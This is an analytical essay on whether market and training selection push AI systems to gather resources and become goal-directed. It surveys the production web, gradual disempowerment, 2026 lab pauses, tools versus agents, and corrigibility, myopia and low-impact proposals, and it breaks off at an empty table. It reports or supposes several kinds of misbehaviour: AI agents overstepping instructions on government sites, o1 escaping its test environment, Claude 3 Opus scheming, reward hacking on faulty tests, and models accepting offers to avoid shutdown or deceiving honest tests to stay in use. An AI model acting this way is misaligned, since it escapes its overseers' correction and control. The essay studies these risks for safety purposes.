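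Markets do not necessarily reward greed. Suppose two investors start with 100 units each, and every year a risky asset either doubles in value or loses 60 per cent, with equal probability, for an average gain of 20 per cent. The bold investor puts everything into the asset. The careful investor puts in one-third of her wealth and keeps the rest in cash, restoring that split every year.

A good year followed by a bad one takes the bold investor from 100 units to 200 and then down to 80. It takes the careful investor from 100 to 133 and then to 107. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the bold investor has 11 units and the careful one has 191. Averaged over all possible runs of luck, the bold investor ends with about 3,830 units and the careful one with 364, but the bold investor's average comes from a few extraordinary runs, and in a typical run he loses most of what he started with. Investing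 one-third gives the highest expected growth rate, and gamblers call choosing the share on that basis the Kelly rule.

How much an investor spends matters too. Suppose a third investor copies the careful one exactly but takes out 5 per cent of his wealth each year to live on. After 45 years he will have a tenth as much as she does. Among equally skilful investors, the one who reinvests the largest share ends up with nearly all the wealth, whether she reinvests out of ambition or because she has no expenses.

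The investors in these examples don't affect the asset's price, as they would in real markets. Blume and Easley found that much the same principle holds when traders set the prices. The market then favours the rule with the highest expected growth in its share of total wealth. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they considered traders who plan their spending over time. If markets are complete (people can trade on every eventuality), only patience and accurate beliefs determine who survives. Taste for risk doesn't affect survival, because these traders adjust how much they save as well as what they buy.

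When markets are incomplete, traders with more accurate beliefs can lose wealth to those with less accurate ones. If over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset, better-informed traders may sensibly decide that saving is a bad deal and spend more now, and so lose wealth to the optimists. Markets for AI risk are incomplete, since nobody can buy insurance that would compensate humanity for losing control of its economy, so we can't assume that the people who judge such risks correctly will end up owning the AI firms.

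### How resources move to the most automated firms

Suppose ten furniture makers have equal capital, and all use AI to order materials and schedule work. In nine of them, a manager approves each decision. The owner of the tenth lets the AI act alone within a budget, so the firm gets cheaper timber and wastes less time. That firm earns 30 per cent a year on its capital while the others earn 10 per cent, and all ten reinvest what they earn.

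After about 13 years, the tenth firm has half of the industry's capital. Suppose it spends 40 per cent of its costs on computing and energy and 20 per cent on wages, while the others spend 10 per cent on computing and energy and 50 per cent on wages. If costs are proportional to capital, computing and energy rise from 13 to 25 per cent of the industry's costs, and wages fall from 47 to 35 per cent. This happens even though every AI system has followed its instructions and no firm has changed its methods.

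Alchian described the same effect in the labour market. If wages rose, every businessman might truthfully tell a survey that he had not cut his staff. But firms that used a lot of labour would fail more often, so the average surviving firm would use less.

A lead this large would rarely last 13 years. Competition would push down the price of furniture, and rivals would copy the tenth firm, so the new routine would spread much sooner. Their suppliers would then come under pressure, because a timber merchant whose staff take a day to answer will lose orders to one whose AI answers in a second.

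The owners can still legally take resources back whenever they like, but an owner who brings back human approval returns to earning 10 per cent while everyone else earns 30. Competition makes this legal power expensive to use, so in practice the AI systems come to hold more resources.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an extreme case of this process. In his story, companies adopt AI tools that recommend business decisions, and managers soon let the tools make those decisions directly. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade mainly with each other, and eventually form a "production web" that can mine, build and manufacture without help from anyone outside it. People enjoy cheap goods for a while. Regulators and even board members gradually lose track of what the companies are doing.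 By the time people realise that the web is using up things they need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to stop it.

Critch argues that it makes little difference which company automates first. If one board refuses, another company takes its place, so changing one participant's behaviour doesn't change the outcome.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied under the post that the story depends on AI systems failing to do what people want. He argued that an AI that served its shareholders well would explain to them what the company was doing and warn them if it threatened their lives. He saw the production web mainly as a failure to align individual systems, and thought that solving that problem would prevent most of the danger. Critch thought that well-aligned systems could still interact badly.

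Christiano is right about harms that fall on a company's own shareholders, but shared harms are harder to prevent. Suppose a thousand companies draw on one aquifer, and each company's shareholders suffer a thousandth of the damage their company does. A perfectly loyal AI would tell them that stopping alone would cost them a lot of money and save very little water. It might help them negotiate a limit with the other 999 companies, perhaps better than human lawyers could, but it couldn't make those companies agree.

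Christiano also argued, in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), that people with aligned AI could copy whatever strategy others were using to gain influence, and so keep roughly the share they started with. Somebody who cares about drinking water can reinvest as much as somebody who doesn't, and spend the money on water later. The investors' example supports this up to a point, because two people with the same savings and investments will see their wealth grow at the same rate whatever they intend to do with it. But they also have to buy food in the meantime. This takes a negligible part of a billionaire's wealth, while someone who lives on wages may have nothing to invest when the wages stop. The argument is therefore much more reassuring for people who own capital.

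### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extended the worry beyond firms in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people lose much of the leverage that kept these institutions responsive to them, even if no AI system seizes anything.

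They also expect the losses to reinforce each other. A firm that grows rich through automation can pay for lobbying against limits on it. A government that gets most of its revenue from such firms has less reason to resist them, much as some governments funded by oil have little need to please their citizens. It would then be harder to use politics to correct economic changes, or economic power to correct political ones.

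The pressure is real, but the argument doesn't establish how strong it is. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, and that nobody has yet seen what happens when a society needs very little human work.

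### Why flying became safer

Competition can also favour safety. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that firms competing to sell AI could together produce an outcome that none of them intended, but they deny that it has to be dangerous. Their best example is aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer through better engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers' demand for safety. An airline that neglects safety can lose a lot of money. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and led to expensive settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

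The other example is nuclear power. Early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. Instead, standards rose, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents. Some analysts think the rules have become strict enough to hold the industry back.

Airlines face pressure over safety from passengers, who choose their airline and could die in a crash. Households seldom know which reactor their electricity came from, so the pressure on reactor operators comes mostly from regulators. If the analysts are right that the rules are excessive, governments restrained a useful technology at considerable cost despite competition between companies and between countries, which counts against the idea that competition always overcomes restraint.

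Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences between these industries and AI. Reactor safety rules can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas advanced AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand the inside of an AI model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants to work towards safety cases for training, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It acknowledges that these are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

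Boudry and Friederich reply that a technology with many uses will face many kinds of test. They add that people can select without fully understanding what they are selecting and still not be selecting blindly, as potato breeders did even though some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. This is a fair answer to the prediction that AI will become selfish, but it doesn't settle whether buyers and regulators can detect resource acquisition that no single system seeks.

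### What can a buyer of AI see?

Competition should make serious, obvious AI failures rarer. If a bookkeeping agent wipes a firm's accounts, the owner notices, cancels the contract and tells other people.

Harm to outsiders is different, because the customer may never hear about it. An agent that breaks into another company's computers while doing its job may look effective to the firm that hired it. Liability law can make the firm pay for the harm, but only if the victim finds out what happened and who was responsible.

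The slow accumulation of resources is even harder to punish. Suppose an agent saves its owner $1,000 a year by using a great deal of computing power, and this raises electricity bills by $2,000 in total, spread over a million households. Society is $1,000 worse off, but the owner's bill rises by only a fifth of a cent, so even an owner with perfect information would keep paying for the agent. There is also no crash to investigate, and each agent causes only a trivial part of the problem.

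Air pollution from cars also harms people other than the buyer, and regulation did much more to reduce it than drivers' choices, which did little on their own. So the aviation precedent holds for AI where the buyer bears the harm. Where other people bear it, the precedent depends on regulators who can measure harms that buyers have no reason to care about.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

The leading AI developers have recently given evidence for both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In June it called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). A company that wanted to slow down but feared being the only one to do so would behave this way.

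A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explained the reasoning with illustrative numbers. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic hurries and a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same calculation, so all of them may hurry even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down.

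AI News reports that OpenAI may also revise its safety requirements if the wider AI landscape changes, provided that it discloses the revision and keeps its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. The second condition weakens if other developers relax their safeguards, because the norm then falls.

However, both companies have also slowed down without being forced to. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models until 1 October, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the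 Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out a system of containment during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model.

Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. When a model advances the frontier, the company will also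 wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The effect of the delay is less clear. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the computers for later stages of training anyway. A third replied that, after such a public statement, someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a sham.

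Amodei thinks competition can instead push companies towards responsible practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and can see more of what a laboratory does than its customers can. But he obviously benefits if people believe it, and he also says that the race to the bottom is "very real". The effect would also weaken if AI took over more of the research and laboratories needed fewer researchers.

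The pauses fit the distinction between visible and invisible harm quite well. OpenAI stopped after incidents that outsiders could understand and object to. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, but it still aimed to protect its model weights and improve the alignment of its own models. Neither company slowed down out of concern that AI firms as a group were gaining too large a share of the world's computing power or income, and it is hard to see why a company would do that alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed coordinating a pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement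 may be difficult.

These episodes are evidence of foresight more than of selection, because the laboratories' leaders are responding to what they expect competition to do. No leading laboratory has gone bankrupt because it paused, or multiplied because it refused to.

### Competition between states

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection apply even less to states than to firms, and barely at all. There are few states, they last a long time, and a country that regulates AI strictly is not replaced by copies of a laxer one. But governments imitate each other and their leaders worry about falling behind, which can push them towards the same policies much faster than selection could.

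In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to keep it that way. Fear of losing can't fully explain this, since a country that is well ahead can slow down a little and still lead. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could take a six-week delay without losing its lead, but not many of them.

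When rivals compete because of what they expect each other to do, they can negotiate an agreement to slow down. A government willing to slow down if its rival did would need a way to check that the rival had done so. Under selection, negotiation comes too late for a firm that has already gone bankrupt because it was careful.

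## Can competition turn tools without goals into goal-directed agents?

The most automated furniture maker pulled ahead because its owner let the AI order timber instead of only recommending what to order. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed calling an AI that only recommends actions a tool and one that takes them an agent. Both work out which action would do best by some measure. A tool then displays the result and leaves the decision to a person, as Google Maps does with routes, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default and thought it would be far safer that way.

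An agent in this sense need not be goal-directed. A goal-directed system chooses actions across varied situations because of the outcomes they lead to. A thermostat acts, but it will keep heating a room with the windows open. Competition could therefore push AI systems from advising to acting without giving them goals. It could also select for systems that merely behave as if they had goals, or lead developers to train systems that have them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

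### Why buyers prefer systems that act

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents in the market. The pressure comes from customers rather than from the tools, because people would rather have a task done for them than get good advice on how to do it. A person who approves every step also limits how fast the process can go. Suppose a purchasing system takes nine minutes to compare suppliers and a manager takes one minute to approve its choice. Removing the approval step would save 10 per cent of the time. If better software cuts the comparison to six seconds, an order takes 66 seconds, and removing the approval step would make the process 11 times as fast. The owner therefore gains more from letting the AI act alone as the AI improves.

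The person may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more if it could ask for cats. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

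The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, and a hospital might sensibly prefer the tool if one disastrous action would do more harm than years of slightly better work would do good. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument about intelligence has held up less well than the economic one, since language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting existing human text, without choosing their data. Even so, as Gwern notes, this training taught GPT-3 to imitate agents remarkably well.

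The market has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are building agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. The agents have also become much more useful. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. People also supervise agents less closely. In an Anthropic project, dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and one person could not have approved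 each step.

The index measures what agents can do, not how many people buy them, and it covers work with a client, a brief and a delivery date. An agent can score well without caring about what happens after delivery.

### Services that finish and stop

Drexler thinks most of the demand will be for work of this kind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as the opposing case, argues that people can get everything they want from advanced AI by combining specialised services. To build a bridge, one service might propose designs, another might estimate costs, and several competing ones might look for flaws. Each service has a limited task and budget, and stops when it finishes. Developing new services is itself a task for services, so the whole system can keep improving without anyone building a single agent with long-term plans. Because each service is short-lived, selection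 also has no lasting unit to act on.

This is a strong case, because a buyer usually wants a tax return filed or a bridge designed, and would gain nothing if the system kept pursuing goals afterwards. Specialised systems can also outperform broader ones, as they did among Qi and colleagues' financial agents. Drexler can also accept most of Gwern's economic argument, since a service that books a flight without asking for approval still stops after booking it.

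Their disagreement matters most for open-ended work, such as running a company. Somebody has to divide that work into services, and that person becomes the slowest step, as the manager did. Drexler could answer that dividing up the work is one more service. But then the collection of services runs the company and adjusts to whatever happens, even if no part of it has a goal that outlasts its task. Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger from agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about them is "assumed, not debated".

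People can also easily turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky pointed out that if a program works out the best action in a separate step, programmers can have it display the action instead of carrying it out. The same separation lets a customer have the program carry the action out. The tool might even recommend this change. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to achieve something with the resources its owner controls. These include the tool itself, so the best plan may involve putting it in charge.

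### Behaving as if there were a goal

Biologists often explain a cactus's spines as if they were its strategy for survival, though the cactus has no plan to stop animals eating it. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that this way of thinking works only when an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose. Some flowering plants don't meet it, because genes in their mitochondria make them unable to produce pollen. This helps those genes spread but doesn't benefit the plant as a whole. Robert A. Wilson, who reviewed the book, thinks that unity of purpose is a matter of degree, since people are seldom wholly unified either.

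Most AI products have little unity of purpose. A bookkeeping agent might be polite because its developer rewarded politeness in training, rent extra servers because owners copied prompts that told it to, and avoid politics because its vendor feared bad publicity. These traits pleased different people for different reasons, so treating the product as an agent trying to multiply would often mispredict its behaviour. An agent that paid its own bills and made its own copies would be more unified, because all its traits would be selected for how well they helped it survive and copy itself. Even then, we couldn't assume it would behave as if it were maximising the number of its copies. Selection doesn't always maximise fitness, so Okasha concluded that biologists must show case by case that it has done so.

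In a reply to Okasha, Gardner (2019) defends talk of goals in biology on practical grounds. People solve logical problems much better when the problems involve agents who want things, so biologists who think in terms of goals notice patterns they would otherwise miss. Thinking this way could also help people predict what a market in AI agents will produce. The simulated creatures that evolved to mine a beach for biomass are easier to understand as foragers than as tiny networks of numbers.

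However, an as-if goal predicts behaviour poorly when conditions change. A cactus grows spines even in a greenhouse with no animals. A bookkeeping agent with a standing instruction to rent extra servers at the end of each month may keep renting them after the firm has moved its accounts elsewhere, whereas an agent whose goal was to process those accounts would stop.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, there may be no fact about which systems have real goals and which only act as if they do. But we can still test whether an agent looks for other servers when we cut off its own, and that is most of what an owner needs to know to limit it.

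### Does training put goals inside?

Training could give a system real goals if having them leads to higher rewards. One way to investigate this is to prove what kind of agent a given selection process favours. In *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), the AI researcher John Wentworth named such results and called for more of them, covering natural selection, machine learning and markets.

His examples include the Kelly rule for investors and the coherence theorems. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can repeat these swaps indefinitely, collecting three pennies each time the agent gets back to the drink it started with. The theorems show that an agent that can't be exploited in this way behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some consistent measure, called utility.

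This result is limited because the utility can be anything, including a preference for using as few processors as possible. The theorems also describe only behaviour, and *Selection Theorems* lists as an open question whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal structure. One reviewer of the post doubted that "agent" is the right concept, because a language model that has only learned to predict text is powerful without resembling an agent.

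Mallen and Shlegeris take a less formal approach in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and strengthens the patterns that led to the reward. They therefore expect training to leave patterns that help cause their own strengthening. This selection happens within one model and needs no rival systems, although competition affects what developers choose to reward.

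Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing tests, and some tests contain mistakes. An agent that always writes correct code will fail the faulty tests, so it will score lower than one that does whatever passes. Mallen and Shlegeris describe several motives that could lead to the highest score. The agent might want reward for its own sake. It might want long-term power and earn rewards so that the developer will deploy it. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits, such as a trick for handling faulty tests, with no wider aim.

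An agent that wants long-term power and one with a patchwork of habits could look the same in training but behave very differently afterwards. The power-seeking agent always has a reason to gather resources, while the other might gather them only when coding, if that had helped it earn rewards in training.

Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons to expect broad motives. A narrow habit doesn't help an agent with an unfamiliar task, but an agent that wants reward can work out how to get it, and training then strengthens that motive. But a few habits may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. Today's models are also far from the highest possible scores. Many never try the tricks that would earn more, and their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text.

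The developer's own checks can make matters worse by favouring agents that want to stay in use. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, the developer credibly offers the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. If the agent only wants reward, it accepts and the developer retrains it, whereas an agent that wants to stay in use declines and passes the test.

Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean only a way of predicting what an AI system will do, and it may be as modest as a preference for closing every opening bracket. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of AI systems reflecting on their own motives, even though this reflection might turn out to be the main influence on those motives. The model is therefore useful for identifying what could happen, but is weak evidence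 about what will.

There is some direct evidence that training can instil values that a model acts to protect. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, which schemed on behalf of animal welfare in certain situations but rarely in general. *If Anyone Builds It* argues more confidently that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix faulty tests. Either a lasting goal or a habit of not giving up would explain o1's persistence.

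### What a capable agent must know

The clearest formal result in this area concerns knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They made these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
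- The probabilities governing what happens next never change.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The agent chooses without randomness. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ (delta) is its failure rate.

Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can calculate an estimate of p that satisfies

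|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an event has a probability of 1/2 and the agent has a failure rate of 10 per cent, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true probability when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within 0.0075 when it can handle goals of 10,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times, and we let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times. A competent robot picks the more likely one. If we repeat the offer with higher numbers and the robot switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, the door must open about 70 per cent of the time. We can learn this from the robot's choices even if nobody can find it by looking inside the robot.

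The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract any such information from an agent that is perfect only at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average, and proves related results for agents that can't observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that the agent need only handle goals that offer two alternatives. Nayebi also stresses that no such theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. An agent that never has to obtain its own servers may know nothing about how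 to get them.

None of this shows that a capable agent will seek resources. The agent in the theorem pursues whatever goal it is given from outside, including using fewer processors. With a good world model, an agent could work out which states have high POWER, but it would still need a reason to go to them. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

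The world-model theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing it does can leave it permanently switched off or permanently poor. But the power-seeking theorems rely in large part on the possibility of such permanent losses. The world-model theorem makes one premise of the single-agent argument more plausible, that a very capable agent could see what resources are good for, but it does not affect the rest of the argument.

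### Knowledge without goals

A world model need not contain an agent, although a general agent must contain a world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building only the model. Its "Scientist AI" has two parts: one generates theories to explain what people have observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty as probabilities. The system is designed to be right about the world and doesn't choose answers for their effects, so more computing power should make it more accurate without making it more goal-directed.

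Bengio's proposal partly avoids Gwern's argument, because a Scientist AI doesn't have to outcompete agents and can instead work alongside them as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Firms could then keep most of the benefits of agents. But the same system would also be very useful for choosing actions. Anyone with access to it could repeatedly ask which action would probably earn the most money, and then take that action. This loop would behave like an agent seeking money, even though the system itself would still have no goals.

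Boudry argued that a chess program's goal lasts only for the game, so he would question whether we need to build systems specially to lack goals. His point probably holds for most of Drexler's services too. It is less convincing for an agent trained on many thousands of different tasks, because traits that helped it in all of them, such as persistence or a reluctance to run out of computing power, could stay with it from one task to the next, as hunger stays with an animal.

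### Accumulation needs none of this

We can observe buyers and developers turning tools into systems that act. The claim that market selection will leave AI products behaving as if they sought resources rests on biology and simulations, and it is reasonable wherever resources help a product spread. The idea that training will give AI systems lasting goals that lead them to seek resources is still a conjecture, but early signs of models protecting their values make it a serious one.

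Resources can flow to AI systems without any of these changes. Suppose hospitals choose between two programs that read medical scans. One analyses each scan once, and the other analyses it 21 times and reports the most common result, which makes it slightly more accurate. If half the hospitals switch from the first program to the second, average computing per scan rises from 1 unit to 11, even though neither program has a goal or does anything except answer.

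The rise in resource use is harder for people to reverse if a program can act on its own, and harder still if it has goals. A hospital can stop paying for the more expensive program. If the program can rent its own machines, the hospital also has to limit what the program can spend. If the program rents machines because it has worked out that they serve its goal, it has a reason to look for a way around that limit.

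## Do corrigible, myopic or low-impact systems prevent accumulation by the population?

Safety researchers have proposed several properties that would remove an agent's reason to get around its owner's limits or make that reason less dangerous. A corrigible system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people in charge. A myopic system gives weight only to its current task or a short period. A low-impact system avoids large side effects and large gains in its own power. A system with limited optimisation accepts a good result instead of searching for the best one.

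Researchers developed corrigibility, myopia and low impact mainly with a single agent in mind, and these properties considerably weaken the argument that a single agent would seek resources. They do much less to stop a population from accumulating resources, unless nearly every system has them and people use the control they provide.

### Corrigibility

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and colleagues listed four conditions for a corrigible agent, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. Such an agent may still gather resources for its task, but people can take them back.

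The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent with ordinary preferences leaves its shutdown button alone only if it has no preference between what it would achieve by staying on and what would follow shutdown. The agent in his proof can make it more or less likely that somebody presses the button, and it cares about what happens afterwards but not about whether it tampered with the button. It reliably interferes to stay on if it prefers what it would achieve that way, and tries to get the button pressed if it prefers what would follow shutdown.

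Thorstad objects that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. This is a good answer for such agents, but Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if training has given the agent the wrong goals.

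One proposal is to train agents to have no preference about when they shut down. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Towards shutdownable agents*. In one training question, a model can shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or shut down after 100,000 steps and deliver one that scores 9 or 7. The training rewards the model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9, and for avoiding the 3 and the 7. It encourages the random choice by giving a smaller reward for a shutdown time that the model has already chosen often.

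The experimenters then tested whether models would sacrifice quality to stay on longer. In one example, a model could make a later shutdown more likely, but it would lose 2 points regardless of when shutdown came. Its average score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A model with no preference about timing should decline. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, accepted such offers 87 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 68 per cent after the new training. For Gemma 4 12B, the rate fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. The new training had some of the intended effect, but all four models tested still accepted most such offers.

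### Myopia

The simplest myopic agent has a discount rate of zero, so it maximises its next reward and ignores all later ones. This would make it useless for most long projects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that gets round this by leaving the foresight to an overseer. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

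where rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, which the experimenters scored with the model's own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its score rose, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. Under MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and much better on the separate ones, because training gave it no credit for writing tests that its program could pass more easily.

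Training likewise won't teach a MONA agent to rent a server today for tomorrow's reward unless the overseer can see why renting is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. They add that MONA only removes an incentive, so an agent that acquired long-term aims in some other way could still pursue them. An overseer trying to expand a business might also approve of renting servers.

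### Low impact

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the best-known power-seeking theorems, also proposed a way to discourage agents from seeking power. In attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent a task and a set of unrelated auxiliary goals, and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve those other goals. The formula in Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is

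R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer chooses λ (lambda) to set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could score 10 on each. Renting a hundred servers would raise both scores to 15. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.67, Turner's default, the agent loses 0.335. It won't rent the servers if they add only 0.2 to its task reward. If renting a single server raised both scores to 11, the agent would lose only 0.067, so it would rent that server for a gain of 0.2.

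The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which matters for shutdown. In one of Turner's small grid worlds, the agent shuts down after two steps, before it can finish its task, unless it disables an off-switch. An ordinary agent disabled the switch, and so did a version penalised only for losses, since staying on never reduces an agent's abilities. The version penalised for both gains and losses left the switch alone and didn't finish its task. Turner generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

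### Limited optimisation

A satisficer takes any option that meets a fixed standard. Bostrom describes an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips, which might count them for ever to become slightly more certain of the number. A satisficer that needs to be only 99 per cent sure can count them once and stop. But nothing prevents it from choosing a drastic plan that also meets the standard.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is an agent designed to make drastic plans unlikely. It ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as the things human bookkeepers do, by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, q. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary actions is a ruinous grab for money. If q is 10 per cent, the agent makes such a grab at most once in 1,000 choices on average, even if every grab ranks near the top, whereas a maximiser might make one every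 time.

These properties leave different gaps when there are many agents.

| Property | What it can cost the owner | What owners can still do | How harm can add up |
|---|---|---|---|
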